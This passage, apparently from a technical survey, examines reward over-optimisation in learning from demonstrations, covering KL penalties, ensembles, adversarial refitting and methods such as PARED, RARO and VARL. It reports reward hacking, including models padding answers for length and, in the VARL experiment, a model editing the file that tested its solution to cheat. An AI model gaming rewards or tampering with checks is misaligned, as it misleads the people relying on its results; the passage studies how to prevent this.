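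| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Returns to the average of unselected answers |
| Bell curve, most variable for poor answers | Can fall below the average |

The last row shows that a fall doesn't require heavy tails. If the reward model is reliable on good answers and erratic on bad ones, the highest scores eventually go to bad answers that got lucky. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where this starts to matter when answers are simply right or wrong. If right answers have a higher average score, $\mu_c>\mu_w$, but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

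$$N^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the averages differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, $N^*$ is about 90. If the averages differ by 2 instead, $N^*$ rises to about 3,000. The formula is an approximation for large $N$, and quality may peak well before $N^*$.

In Sun and van der Schaar's experiment, the rewards that compared demonstrations with model answers lowered quality from two samples onwards, so $Q$ must have sloped downwards over much of its range for those rewards. With the tailored reward, quality was still improving at 50 samples. This is good evidence about roughly the top 2% of its scores but almost none about the top 0.1%, where reinforcement learning could take the model. Gui and colleagues' simulations show that quality can start to fall late. With moderately heavy tails, it always did so before 512 samples. With lighter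 tails (30 degrees of freedom), it was still rising at 512, although it must eventually return to the average.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty should keep the chatbot close to answers that the reward model can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it may not do so if the reward is heavy-tailed. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

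Suppose that under the reference model, the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that gives answers scoring above 1,000 just 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has an average score of at least about 10. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers scoring above 100,000 just 0.01% of the time, its average score is still at least about 10, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. The divergence can be made as small as you like without lowering the average score, because the score of the rare answers grows faster than the penalty for making them more common. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so if the rare ones score highly only because of errors in the reward, the customers gain nothing.

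Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty works if error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Quality then rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03, so the penalty would easily have outweighed the gain. A more effective search might find strings that the model overrates by more.

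Best-of-$N$ can't exploit a heavy tail as easily, because it has to find a high-scoring answer by sampling. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, the expected reward of best-of-$N$ grows no faster than a power of $\log N$. This limits the score, but quality can still return to the average, as it does in the simulations.

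With the exact log-ratio reward, no policy can get a large average reward for almost no KL from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The average reward under any policy $\pi$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{SFT})$, which can't exceed $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, so the chatbot has to move at least 10 nats from $\pi_0$ to average 10 points. This limit protects the chatbot only if the company measures the KL penalty from $\pi_0$ and not from $\pi_{SFT}$. If the reward is a classifier's logits, the limit holds only where the classifier is accurate, and classifiers are least reliable on rare answers.

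The protection doesn't stop quality from falling once the company allows a large KL, because the log-ratio's errors are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence also explains the decline Gao and colleagues measured. If reward models are light-tailed and quality falls anyway, the features that earn undeserved points must also tend to make answers worse.

### Features that accompany quality

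Length is a familiar example. Suppose that in the company's training data, every useful step in an answer takes 50 words. A reward of 1 point per step and a reward of 0.02 points per word then give every training answer the same score, so the data favours neither, and a network may well learn a mixture. The two rewards differ only once the chatbot is optimised, because it can then add 500 words of padding to an answer and gain 10 points under the per-word reward but none under the per-step reward. Gao and colleagues report that their optimised policies sometimes wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

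In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to ranked behaviour in simulated control tasks. The rewards predicted unseen preferences almost perfectly, but policies trained on them often performed badly. The rewards relied on features that merely correlated with high rank, and optimisation led the policies to states where those features no longer accompanied good behaviour. Irrelevant inputs, noisy preferences and missing information about the true state made the problem worse.

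Accuracy on held-out data can't reveal this kind of fault, because the held-out data contain the same coincidence. A test needs answers in which the coincidence doesn't hold. The company could pad some of the agent's answers with empty sentences and see whether their scores rise, or shorten them without removing a step and see whether their scores fall. This takes very little work, but someone has to suspect length first. Source heterogeneity is harder to test for, since it can involve any habit that distinguishes two authors.

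### KL budgets and early stopping

The simplest safeguard is to stop training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty worked no better than early stopping. At a given KL distance from the initial model, the penalty raised the learned reward, but none of the penalties they tried measurably improved the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

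How large should the budget be? Aouad and colleagues derive an upper limit on the improvement from $M$ comparisons and a budget of $K$ nats, assuming that the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, which determines how far comparisons for one prompt help with another. Beyond $K=\log(1+2pM)$, a larger budget can't raise the limit, so further movement only adds risk. With 10,000 comparisons, that point is about 7.6 nats if $p$ is 0.1 and 3.0 nats if $p$ is 0.001. Nobody knows $p$ for support answers, so the formula is less useful for setting the budget than for estimating how it should grow with more data. It suggests that ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

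A KL budget also can't be copied from one method to another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$N$ to reach the same gold score, so a limit of 4 nats that suits best-of-$N$ might stop reinforcement learning long before its peak. KL doesn't measure whether a change is harmful, either. Rewording every greeting might use several nats, while making up a line-test reading in one answer in a hundred might use very few.

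### Choosing N or λ on held-out judgements

The company can find the peak directly by paying people to judge some answers. If judges rate 30 answers to each of 100 questions, the company can use the reward model's rankings to calculate the average quality of best-of-$N$ for every $N$ up to 30 from the same 3,000 ratings. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, so does the average quality of the chosen answer as $N$ grows, and the company can stop at the first $N$ where another sample no longer helps. Random variation can produce a false peak, so the company should use half the questions to choose $N$ and the other half to check the choice.

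Gui and colleagues tested a procedure like this on their 65 combinations of task and reward model. If the top-scoring answers in one half of the data were worse than average, they limited $N$ to the value that had worked best there, then measured accuracy on the other half. The limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations with this problem, but by only 0.9 points on average across all 65, because most needed no limit. A simpler method, which always picks one of the 32 answers at random but favours higher-ranked ones, did almost as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.7 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations needed a limit nearly as well as the top-scoring answers did.

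Judging a pool of answers doesn't test larger values of $N$. The result also may not hold if the reward model's input changes. In another of their experiments, a reward model scored mathematics answers either with the question, or without it and in a different chat format. With the question, accuracy peaked at 64 samples and had barely fallen by 256. Without it, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and then fell by 6 points. When they hid the question but kept the original format, accuracy did not clearly fall, so the change of format may have been partly responsible. The company would therefore need to repeat its test even if it changed only the template around its answers.

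Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no judgements. It fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the higher-scoring group as the right answers, and uses a formula to estimate when wrong answers will take over. With a reward derived from demonstrations, however, the higher-scoring group may just be the answers that sound most like the agent. Gui and colleagues found that a different measure, based only on the spread of the highest scores, didn't help identify troubled combinations.

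Choosing $\lambda$ seems to take more compute, because each value requires training another model. Aouad and colleagues' reweighting method approximates the policy that KL-penalised training aims for without that training. They sampled 8,192 answers per prompt and weighted each one in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the KL penalty. The company could judge a smaller pool of answers once and reweight it for several values of $\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, a few answers carry nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable. The method also can't detect problems with answers that reinforcement learning would find but sampling would miss.

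### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will usually get an ordinary score from the others. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating a particular bad answer. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the five scores is too high only once in 100,000 cases. If all five make the same mistake because they learned it from the same data, the lowest score is too high 10% of the time, as often as a single model's score.

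Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a design based on Gao and colleagues' experiment. They optimised either the ensemble's lowest score or its average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. This almost eliminated over-optimisation with best-of-$N$, but preventing it with reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty. The ensembles still helped when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

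*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models that agreed on familiar answers gave very different scores to the answers produced after optimisation. Ensembles rely on this kind of disagreement to detect errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all members shared some errors.

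Shared errors are a particular worry for the broadband company because five classifiers trained to tell $\pi_{SFT}$ from $\pi_0$ will all learn to score the "Sam" signature highly and with confidence. Disagreement among them can reveal errors that arise by chance in training, but not a systematic difference between the two sources. Training each classifier on a different demonstrator would be more useful. If the company had answers from five agents, a habit peculiar to one of them would score highly under only one reward model.

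Another drawback of an uncertainty penalty, which Sun and van der Schaar also recommend exploring, is that it can stop a model from surpassing its demonstrator. Suppose a familiar kind of answer has an estimated reward of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unfamiliar kind has an estimated reward of 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the company subtracts one standard deviation from each estimate, the two tie at 4.5. With any larger penalty, it sends the familiar answer, even if the unfamiliar one is better. Answers better than the agent's are necessarily unfamiliar to a reward model trained on the agent's answers, so a large enough penalty leaves the model imitating the agent.

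Newer methods try to adjust the amount of caution. Gui and colleagues describe inference-time pessimism (2025), a selection rule whose results should not get worse with more samples, and Best-of-Tails (2026), which becomes more or less cautious depending on how heavy-tailed the scores look. They could not compare either method with their own limit on $N$ because the public dataset lacked some information these methods need.

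### Adding a few human comparisons

None of these safeguards makes the reward model penalise dead links. In the router example, complete steps earned the same reward whether or not the link worked. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of answers that differ only in the link and prefer the working one 90 times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer with the working link should score $\log 9$, or about 2.2 points, more than the other, with a standard error of about 0.33. With $\beta=1$ and $\pi_0$ as the reference model, optimising this reward takes working links from four times as common as dead ones to 36 times as common.

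Developers can fit a reward to both kinds of data at once. Zeng and colleagues set out a likelihood for demonstrations and another for comparisons, and the obvious way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$\max_r\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi_r(y|x)\big]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the policy that the reward $r$ implies, as in maximum-likelihood IRL. The weight $w$ matters when the demonstrations and comparisons disagree. If the company has 10,000 demonstrations and 100 comparisons and counts each example equally, the comparisons contribute only about 1% of the total, and a habit that the agent shows consistently may outweigh them.

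Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) developed a method of this kind in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*. It trains the reward and the policy together on demonstrations and comparisons. They report that it outperformed standard reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO, especially when good comparisons were scarce, as they would be for the company.

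A hundred comparisons can correct a fault the company already knows about, but they can't replace the demonstrations. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained only on comparisons learned little until they had about 2,000 of them. Comparisons can also introduce faults, because people sometimes reward what merely looks right. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

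Whether judges come across an unnoticed fault depends heavily on which answers they see. If one answer in a thousand has a fault, 100 random pairs have only an 18% chance of including it. But if the fault earns a very high score, it appears in 63% of the answers that best-of-1,000 selects, so judges who compare those answers with ordinary ones will see it almost at once.

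## Refitting the reward as the model changes

Suppose the company optimises too hard, and 93% of the chatbot's answers are now poor ones that end with "Happy surfing!", a phrase the agent uses 1% of the time. The classifier that supplies the reward still adds 0.7 points for the phrase, because it learned from answers by $\pi_0$, which used the phrase half as often as the agent. If the company retrained the classifier on the chatbot's current answers, the phrase would become strong evidence that the chatbot, rather than the agent, wrote an answer, and the classifier would subtract about 4.5 points for it.

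Retraining needs new samples from the chatbot but no human judgements, so the company can do it as often as its compute allows. But retraining also changes the final result of the optimisation.

### The adversarial loop

The company would repeat these steps:

1. Sample answers from the current chatbot.
2. Retrain the discriminator to tell them from the agent's answers.
3. Update the chatbot by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score as the reward.
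4. Return to step 1 with the updated chatbot.

This is adversarial imitation, and its best-known form is GAIL, one of the methods that D-REX outscored on most tasks. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) wanted to avoid the slow process of first inferring a reward and then training a policy on it. They borrowed from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes each round of the algorithm as one gradient step on the discriminator followed by one reinforcement learning step on the policy, with a bonus for varied actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything at equilibrium.

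Language models also needed the reinforcement learning step because they pick discrete tokens, and no gradient passes through that choice. They therefore can't learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, as an image generator can. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) credit work from 2017 with getting around this problem by treating the discriminator's score as a reward. Sun and van der Schaar avoided the loop, but several groups have since made it work on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

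### Why the loop leads back to the demonstrator

With an ideal discriminator, the reward for an answer is $\log(\pi_D/\pi)$, where $\pi$ is now the current policy and not $\pi_0$. The loop stops changing the policy only when $\pi$ is already the best response to the reward fitted against it. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ measured from $\pi_0$, this means

$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_0\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_D}{\pi}\Big)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\pi\;\propto\;\pi_0\Big(\frac{\pi_D}{\pi_0}\Big)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

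Collecting the powers of $\pi$ on one side gives the second expression, which has the same form as the extrapolation formula, with $\lambda=1/(1+\beta)$. With refitting, a penalty of $\beta=0.5$ gives $\lambda=0.67$, compared with $\lambda=2$ when the reward was fitted once. Weakening the penalty brings $\lambda$ closer to 1 but never past it.

In the signature-phrase example, extrapolation raised the share of good answers to 93% before the phrase came to dominate the answers. Refitting prevents that, but it also holds the share of good answers to the agent's 69%, because the discriminator can't distinguish a harmful excess from a helpful one. If the agent includes the right step in 80% of answers and the chatbot in 95%, the step becomes evidence that the chatbot wrote the answer, and the retrained reward subtracts about 1.6 points for it.

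The reward also becomes harder to estimate as the chatbot improves. Suppose the agent gives complete steps 60% of the time. If the chatbot does so 20% of the time, the difference equals two standard errors with about 10 answers from each source. When the chatbot reaches 55%, the same certainty requires nearly 800 answers from each source, and most of what a discriminator learns from a smaller sample is noise.

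Developers usually keep some older samples in the discriminator's training data so that it can still recognize tricks the model used earlier. This weakens the pull back to the demonstrator. If half of the model answers always come from $\pi_0$, an ideal discriminator compares the agent ($\pi_D$) with an even mixture of $\pi_0$ and the chatbot's current policy $\pi$. Without a KL penalty, the loop then settles where that mixture equals $\pi_D$, so $\pi=2\pi_D-\pi_0$ (as long as no probability is negative). The chatbot still extrapolates beyond the agent, but by a fixed and modest amount. If the agent includes the right step 60% of the time and $\pi_0$ does so 40% of the time, the chatbot settles at 80%. A phrase that $\pi_0$ uses 0.5% of the time and the agent 1% settles at only 1.5%.

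### Self-play fine-tuning

SPIN refits the reward without training a separate reward model. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ answers the prompts. DPO-style training then produces $\pi_{t+1}$, using the demonstrations as the preferred responses and the answers from $\pi_t$ as the rejected ones. The next round uses new answers from $\pi_{t+1}$.

The usual loss for such comparisons is lowest when the implied reward equals the log-ratio of the two sources. In SPIN, the implied reward is $\beta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$, where $\beta$ sets how costly it is to move away from the last round's model. Setting this equal to $\log(\pi_D/\pi_t)$, up to a constant, gives

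$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t\Big(\frac{\pi_D}{\pi_t}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\pi_t$ equals $\pi_D$, the ratio is 1 for every answer and the next round leaves the model unchanged. Any other $\pi_t$ changes in the next round, so the demonstrator is the only fixed point among models that can produce all of its answers.

A single round can still overshoot. Take the agent who gives complete steps 60% of the time and a chatbot that starts at 20%, and group all other answers together. If each round trains to the exact optimum, the chatbot's share of complete steps changes like this:

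| Round | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=2/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 79% |
| 2 | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 55% | 65% |
| 4 | 57% | 57% |

With $\beta=2/3$, the first round is reward extrapolation with $\lambda=1.5$, which moves the chatbot well past the agent. Complete steps are then more common in the chatbot's answers than in the agent's, so the second round pushes their rate back down. If customers want complete steps, the company should have stopped after round 1. At $\beta=1/2$, the chatbot's rate of complete steps would alternate between 20% and 90% forever.

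*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after SFT on a public set of conversations. Training with its method, SPIN, on 50,000 of the model's own answers matched DPO with 62,000 new comparisons in the first round and beat it on most benchmarks in the second. SPIN needed much less annotation, but this result compares it with another training method, not with the demonstrator. Sun and van der Schaar measured a slight drop with SPIN, which is consistent with the method's fixed point.

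### PARED: a reward with eight named features

The clearest test of refitting comes from Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, who trained the same model with a frozen reward and with a refitted one. Their method, PARED, keeps the reward small enough to read. It reduces each response to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, each from 1 to 10, which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model assigns
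- five numbers that describe the mix of topics in the response, based on its vocabulary
- its length in tokens

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 terms. The reward is $\log D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output. Wiliński and colleagues prove that this discriminator has nothing left to learn exactly when the averages of all 44 terms match. The target is therefore feature matching, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

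OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations by answering each of 2,000 prompts from HH-RLHF twice, once for adults and once for children. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. One copy served both audiences, but each audience had its own discriminator. The refitted runs updated the discriminator before each batch of rewards, with half the weight on the initial data and half on recent responses and their matching demonstrations.

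Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model with the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged every pair of responses in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs where the two verdicts disagreed. SFT alone won 79.0% of the remaining pairs. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning with and without length as a feature.

| Starting model | Reward | Eight features | Seven features (no length) |
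|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| SFT model | Refitted | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Original model | Frozen | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Original model | Refitted | 72.1% | 84.6% |

Training the SFT model with the refitted reward raised its win rate by nearly 7 points, while training it with the frozen reward lowered it by 21. In a direct comparison, the model trained with the refitted reward beat the other 84.2% of the time.

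### How the frozen reward failed

Under the frozen reward, the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The coefficients show how. Length had positive weights for both audiences, and so did its square, so each extra token was worth more than the last. For adults, these two terms alone add 2.4 points when a response grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, which multiplies the odds of $D$ by more than 10. (Length also interacts with the other features, so this isn't the full effect.)

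Wiliński and colleagues also tracked the discriminator's AUC, the chance that a random demonstration scores higher than a random response from the model. An AUC of 0.5 means the discriminator can't separate the two. Under the frozen reward, the AUC fell to 0.076, so the model's responses outscored the demonstrations about 92% of the time. The reward scored the model far above GPT-5.1, while the judge rated it much worse than it was after SFT.

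They describe an AUC this far below 0.5 as a warning sign. It is one, but successful reward extrapolation should produce the same result, because a model that surpasses its demonstrator should also outscore the demonstrations. The AUC alone therefore can't distinguish success from failure. Here the length of the responses revealed the problem, and the eight named features made the cause easy to find. A neural reward model would have produced the same AUC without showing which feature was responsible.

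With refitting, length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the AUC stayed near 0.54. The discriminator still used length as a feature, but it could no longer reward responses that were already too long.

The frozen reward did much less harm when training began from the original model, and response lengths stayed close to those of the demonstrations. One possible reason is that the discriminator had more to learn from, since it could separate the original model's responses from the demonstrations fairly well (AUC 0.83). After SFT the AUC started at 0.52, so there was hardly any real difference left to learn, and the fitted coefficients may have mostly reflected noise. If so, a frozen reward that compares a good SFT policy with its own demonstrations is an especially poor target for heavy optimisation.

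The last column of the table complicates the case for refitting. With length removed, the frozen reward did almost as well as the refitted one, and it still improved on SFT. Someone who knew that length was the shortcut could have fixed the problem by deleting one feature. Refitting is most useful against shortcuts that nobody has spotted. (The two columns come from separate rounds of judging, so small differences between them mean little.)

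During the refitted run after SFT, a measure of the distance between the model's features and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 while judged quality improved, so refitting didn't work only by making the model more like GPT-5.1. The initial data that stayed in the discriminator's training set could explain some of this drift, but not the extra length, because the SFT model's responses were already longer than the demonstrations.

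### How far the PARED results extend

Comparison with two simpler methods helps show what the discriminator contributed. DPO, starting from the SFT model and treating demonstrations as preferred to saved responses, reached 82.0%. Reinforcement learning on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 73.8%, below SFT alone. For Qwen, learning the feature weights from the demonstrations therefore worked better than maximising the two features that sound desirable.

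For Gemma 3 4B the order was reversed, with the plain average of the two scores reaching a win rate of 75.9% and PARED reaching 61.8%. PARED still improved on the 50.1% after SFT, mostly on responses for children. When PARED started from the original Gemma model, without SFT, it scored 51.7%, which is no clear improvement. That run reduced the feature distance by only 10%, compared with 69% for Qwen, so training may have failed to optimize the reward.

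On a different set of prompts, UltraFeedback, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen reached 56.1% with SFT alone, 66.6% with PARED starting from the SFT model, and 71.7% with PARED starting from the original model. PARED also helped when there were only 500 demonstrations, reaching 65.5% after SFT, compared with 57.9% for SFT alone.

The reward helped less when it was used only to select responses. Wiliński and colleagues fitted it to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from responses by GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, then used it to pick the best of 16 responses, which beat a random alternative 58.2% of the time. This pairing lowered quality in Sun and van der Schaar's experiment, so restricting the discriminator to eight features may have kept it from relying on GPT-5.1's phrasing. The restriction didn't remove source heterogeneity altogether. The discriminator's AUC was 0.875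 here, but only 0.676 when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the demonstration instructions and one without. Part of that gap reflects which model wrote the response, and part may reflect real differences in quality between the two models.

None of these win rates compares a trained model with the GPT-5.1 demonstrations, so PARED gives no evidence that a model surpassed its demonstrator. Wiliński and colleagues list other limits. They relied on a single AI judge, which may favour certain styles or lengths. Their confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs. They tested only one set of features and two audiences. The discriminator's signal also weakens by construction as the policy approaches the demonstrations.

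### RARO: comparing expert and model answers side by side

A discriminator that sees one answer at a time is particularly unreliable when the model's answers are nearly as good as the demonstrator's. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, found that its judgements approached random guessing and made training unstable. In their method, RARO, a critic sees the expert's and the model's answers to the same question, reasons about them in writing, and then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. A single language model serves as both critic and policy. It earns rewards as the critic for identifying the expert's answer, and as the policy for fooling the critic.

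The tie option reduces the noise in the reward. In most experiments, the critic earned 1 point for a correct identification and 0.55 for declaring a tie, while the policy earned 1 for deceiving the critic and 0.6 for a tie. Guessing would earn the critic 0.5 on average, so it does better to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. The policy then gets a steady 0.6 when the critic can't tell its answer from the expert's, instead of 0 or 1 at random. On mathematics problems, the critic's rate of declaring ties settled at about 70%.

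Half of the critic's training pairs came from a store of past answers. Without this store, the policy cycled through a few tricks that the critic no longer detected, and eventually the critic labeled every pair a tie. On the mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% accuracy with the full method, 35.4% without the store, 36.9% when the critic was given single answers instead of pairs, and 38.6% without the tie option.

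The table compares RARO with SFT and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer. All the models are from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Task | Model size | SFT | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, win rate against the expert's | 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

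RARO came close to RLVR on the number puzzle, although it never used a program to check answers and its demonstrations contained no reasoning. The model learned to try combinations, reject those that failed and try again. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with RLVR, and RARO also needed more steps.

But the model did not surpass its demonstrator on any of the tasks. On the two with checkable answers it could not, because the expert answers were all correct. (GPT-5 wrote the puzzle solutions, and the researchers discarded puzzles it couldn't solve.) Poetry is the better test; the expert poems came from the Poetry Foundation's collection, and GPT-5 judged which of two poems was better. RARO's win rate was 25.0%, where 50% would be parity. Letting the critic choose among 16 poems did not change the win rate, although the same procedure raised accuracy in mathematics from 57.8% to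 68.4%.

Scores on the poems also swung up and down during training. A larger model or longer training might close the gap, but the rewards don't encourage the policy to surpass the expert. If its poems became recognisably better than the expert's, the critic would get more reward by learning to identify the weaker poem as the expert's.

### Energy-based fine-tuning: matching features directly

The discriminator isn't essential to refitting. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, compare demonstrations with the model's own samples through the internal activations of a frozen language model, and train the policy to make the averages agree. In simplified form, if $\phi(y)$ is the list of features for an answer, and $\mu_D$ and $\mu_\pi$ are the averages for the demonstrator and the current model, reducing $\tfrac12\|\mu_D-\mu_\pi\|^2$ is the same as training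 on the reward

$$r(y)=\phi(y)\cdot(\mu_D-\mu_\pi)$$

If the agent includes the right step in 80% of answers and the chatbot in 60%, the reward for including it is 0.2 points. The reward falls to zero when the chatbot's rate reaches 80%, and to −0.1 at 90%. It changes automatically with $\mu_\pi$, so there is no second network to train or to destabilise the first.

Jelassi and colleagues report that the method matched RLVR and beat SFT in accuracy on two kinds of coding task and on translation, and predicted held-out text better than either. Wiliński and colleagues point out that it learns no weights for named properties, so people can't see from the weights what it rewards, as they can with PARED. The objective is met once the model matches the demonstrator's averages, and the main comparisons are with other training methods, which leaves open whether any model surpassed its demonstrator.

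### VARL: matching style while a program checks the result

Since refitting pulls the model back to the demonstrator in everything the discriminator can see, going further needs a reward from somewhere else. Damani and colleagues use a program that checks answers. Their method, VARL, multiplies its verdict by the discriminator's output:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}D(x,y)&\text{if the answer passes the check}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

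The reward uses the probability $D$ instead of the logit because the logit can give a correct answer a lower reward than one that fails the check. A correct answer that looks machine-written might have $D=0.2$, which is a logit of −1.39, while failing the check gives 0. With $D$ as the reward, the model gets 0.2 for passing and can get more by also resembling the demonstrations.

Here the fading signal does little harm. When the discriminator can no longer tell the sources apart, every passing answer earns 0.5, so the model can raise its average reward only by passing more often. In principle, it can therefore match the demonstrator's style and still surpass its accuracy.

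In the first of three experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to fix faulty programs from 22,000 human repairs. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 50% to 65%, about as much as RLVR. The model trained with RLVR tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to, while the one trained with VARL made small edits like those in the human repairs. Training with a discriminator and no check also led to small edits but didn't improve accuracy, which means the discriminator had not learned from examples of correct repairs what makes a repair correct.

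No program could check the quality of stories, so an AI judge compared each one with a human story from Reddit. A second judge, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation. VARL raised the win rate against the human stories from 2% to 22%, far short of the 50% that would mean parity. RLVR scored slightly higher, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. The choice of features mattered here too. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier.

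In the third experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved number puzzles but could cheat by editing the file that tested its solution. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, 10% of which cheated. When trained with SFT and then RLVR, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, it cheated 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating did increase around step 30 of VARL training, and Damani and colleagues think that the discriminator then began to classify it as typical of the model.

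The model did better than its demonstrator on this one fault. Matching the demonstrator with an ideal discriminator should have let cheating settle near 10%. Damani and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their discriminator also trained on a sample of all the model's earlier passing answers, so it may have kept penalizing cheating long after the burst of cheating ended.

The broadband company could use the same design for dead links by having a program test whether each link in an answer opens a page, then multiplying the result by the discriminator's score. The chatbot could then send fewer dead links than the agent, while refitting kept the rest of its answers close to the agent's. It would still repeat the agent's error about a billing rule, because no program checks for that error and the discriminator treats it as part of how the agent writes.

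## Testing whether a model has surpassed its demonstrator

Suppose the company has optimised its chatbot, and the reward model now scores the chatbot's answers above the agent's. This doesn't show that customers get better help, because the score would have risen either way. With the log-ratio reward $r=\log(\pi_D/\pi_0)$, the optimised policy is $\pi_\lambda\propto\pi_0\exp(\lambda r)$, and its average reward changes with $\lambda$ at the rate

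$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}[r]=\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}(r)\ge 0$$

Every $\lambda$ above 1 therefore gives a higher average reward than the demonstrator's, unless all answers have the same reward. The company could predict this before the chatbot wrote any answers. Retraining the classifier doesn't help, because it can detect that the chatbot's answers differ from the agent's but not which are better.

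### Measures that don't depend on the learned reward

The most reliable measure is a result that can be checked by a program or against records. A program can test whether a link opens, and a company's records show whether a customer contacted it again about the same fault. But these checks cover only part of what makes an answer good, and a model can exploit gaps in them, as D-REX's Q\*bert player did. They also can't show that a model has surpassed a demonstrator who already gets everything right, as in RARO's number puzzles.

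The company needs judges to assess politeness or clarity. It could ask experienced support staff to compare answers without knowing who wrote them, after removing giveaways such as the "Sam" signature. People make mistakes even on simple comparisons. Brown and colleagues collected six labels for each pair of T-REX's game recordings, and in some games the majority label was still wrong more than a third of the time.

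Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%. If judges pick the better answer with probability $q$, a true win rate of $p$ appears as

$$p_{\text{observed}}=qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

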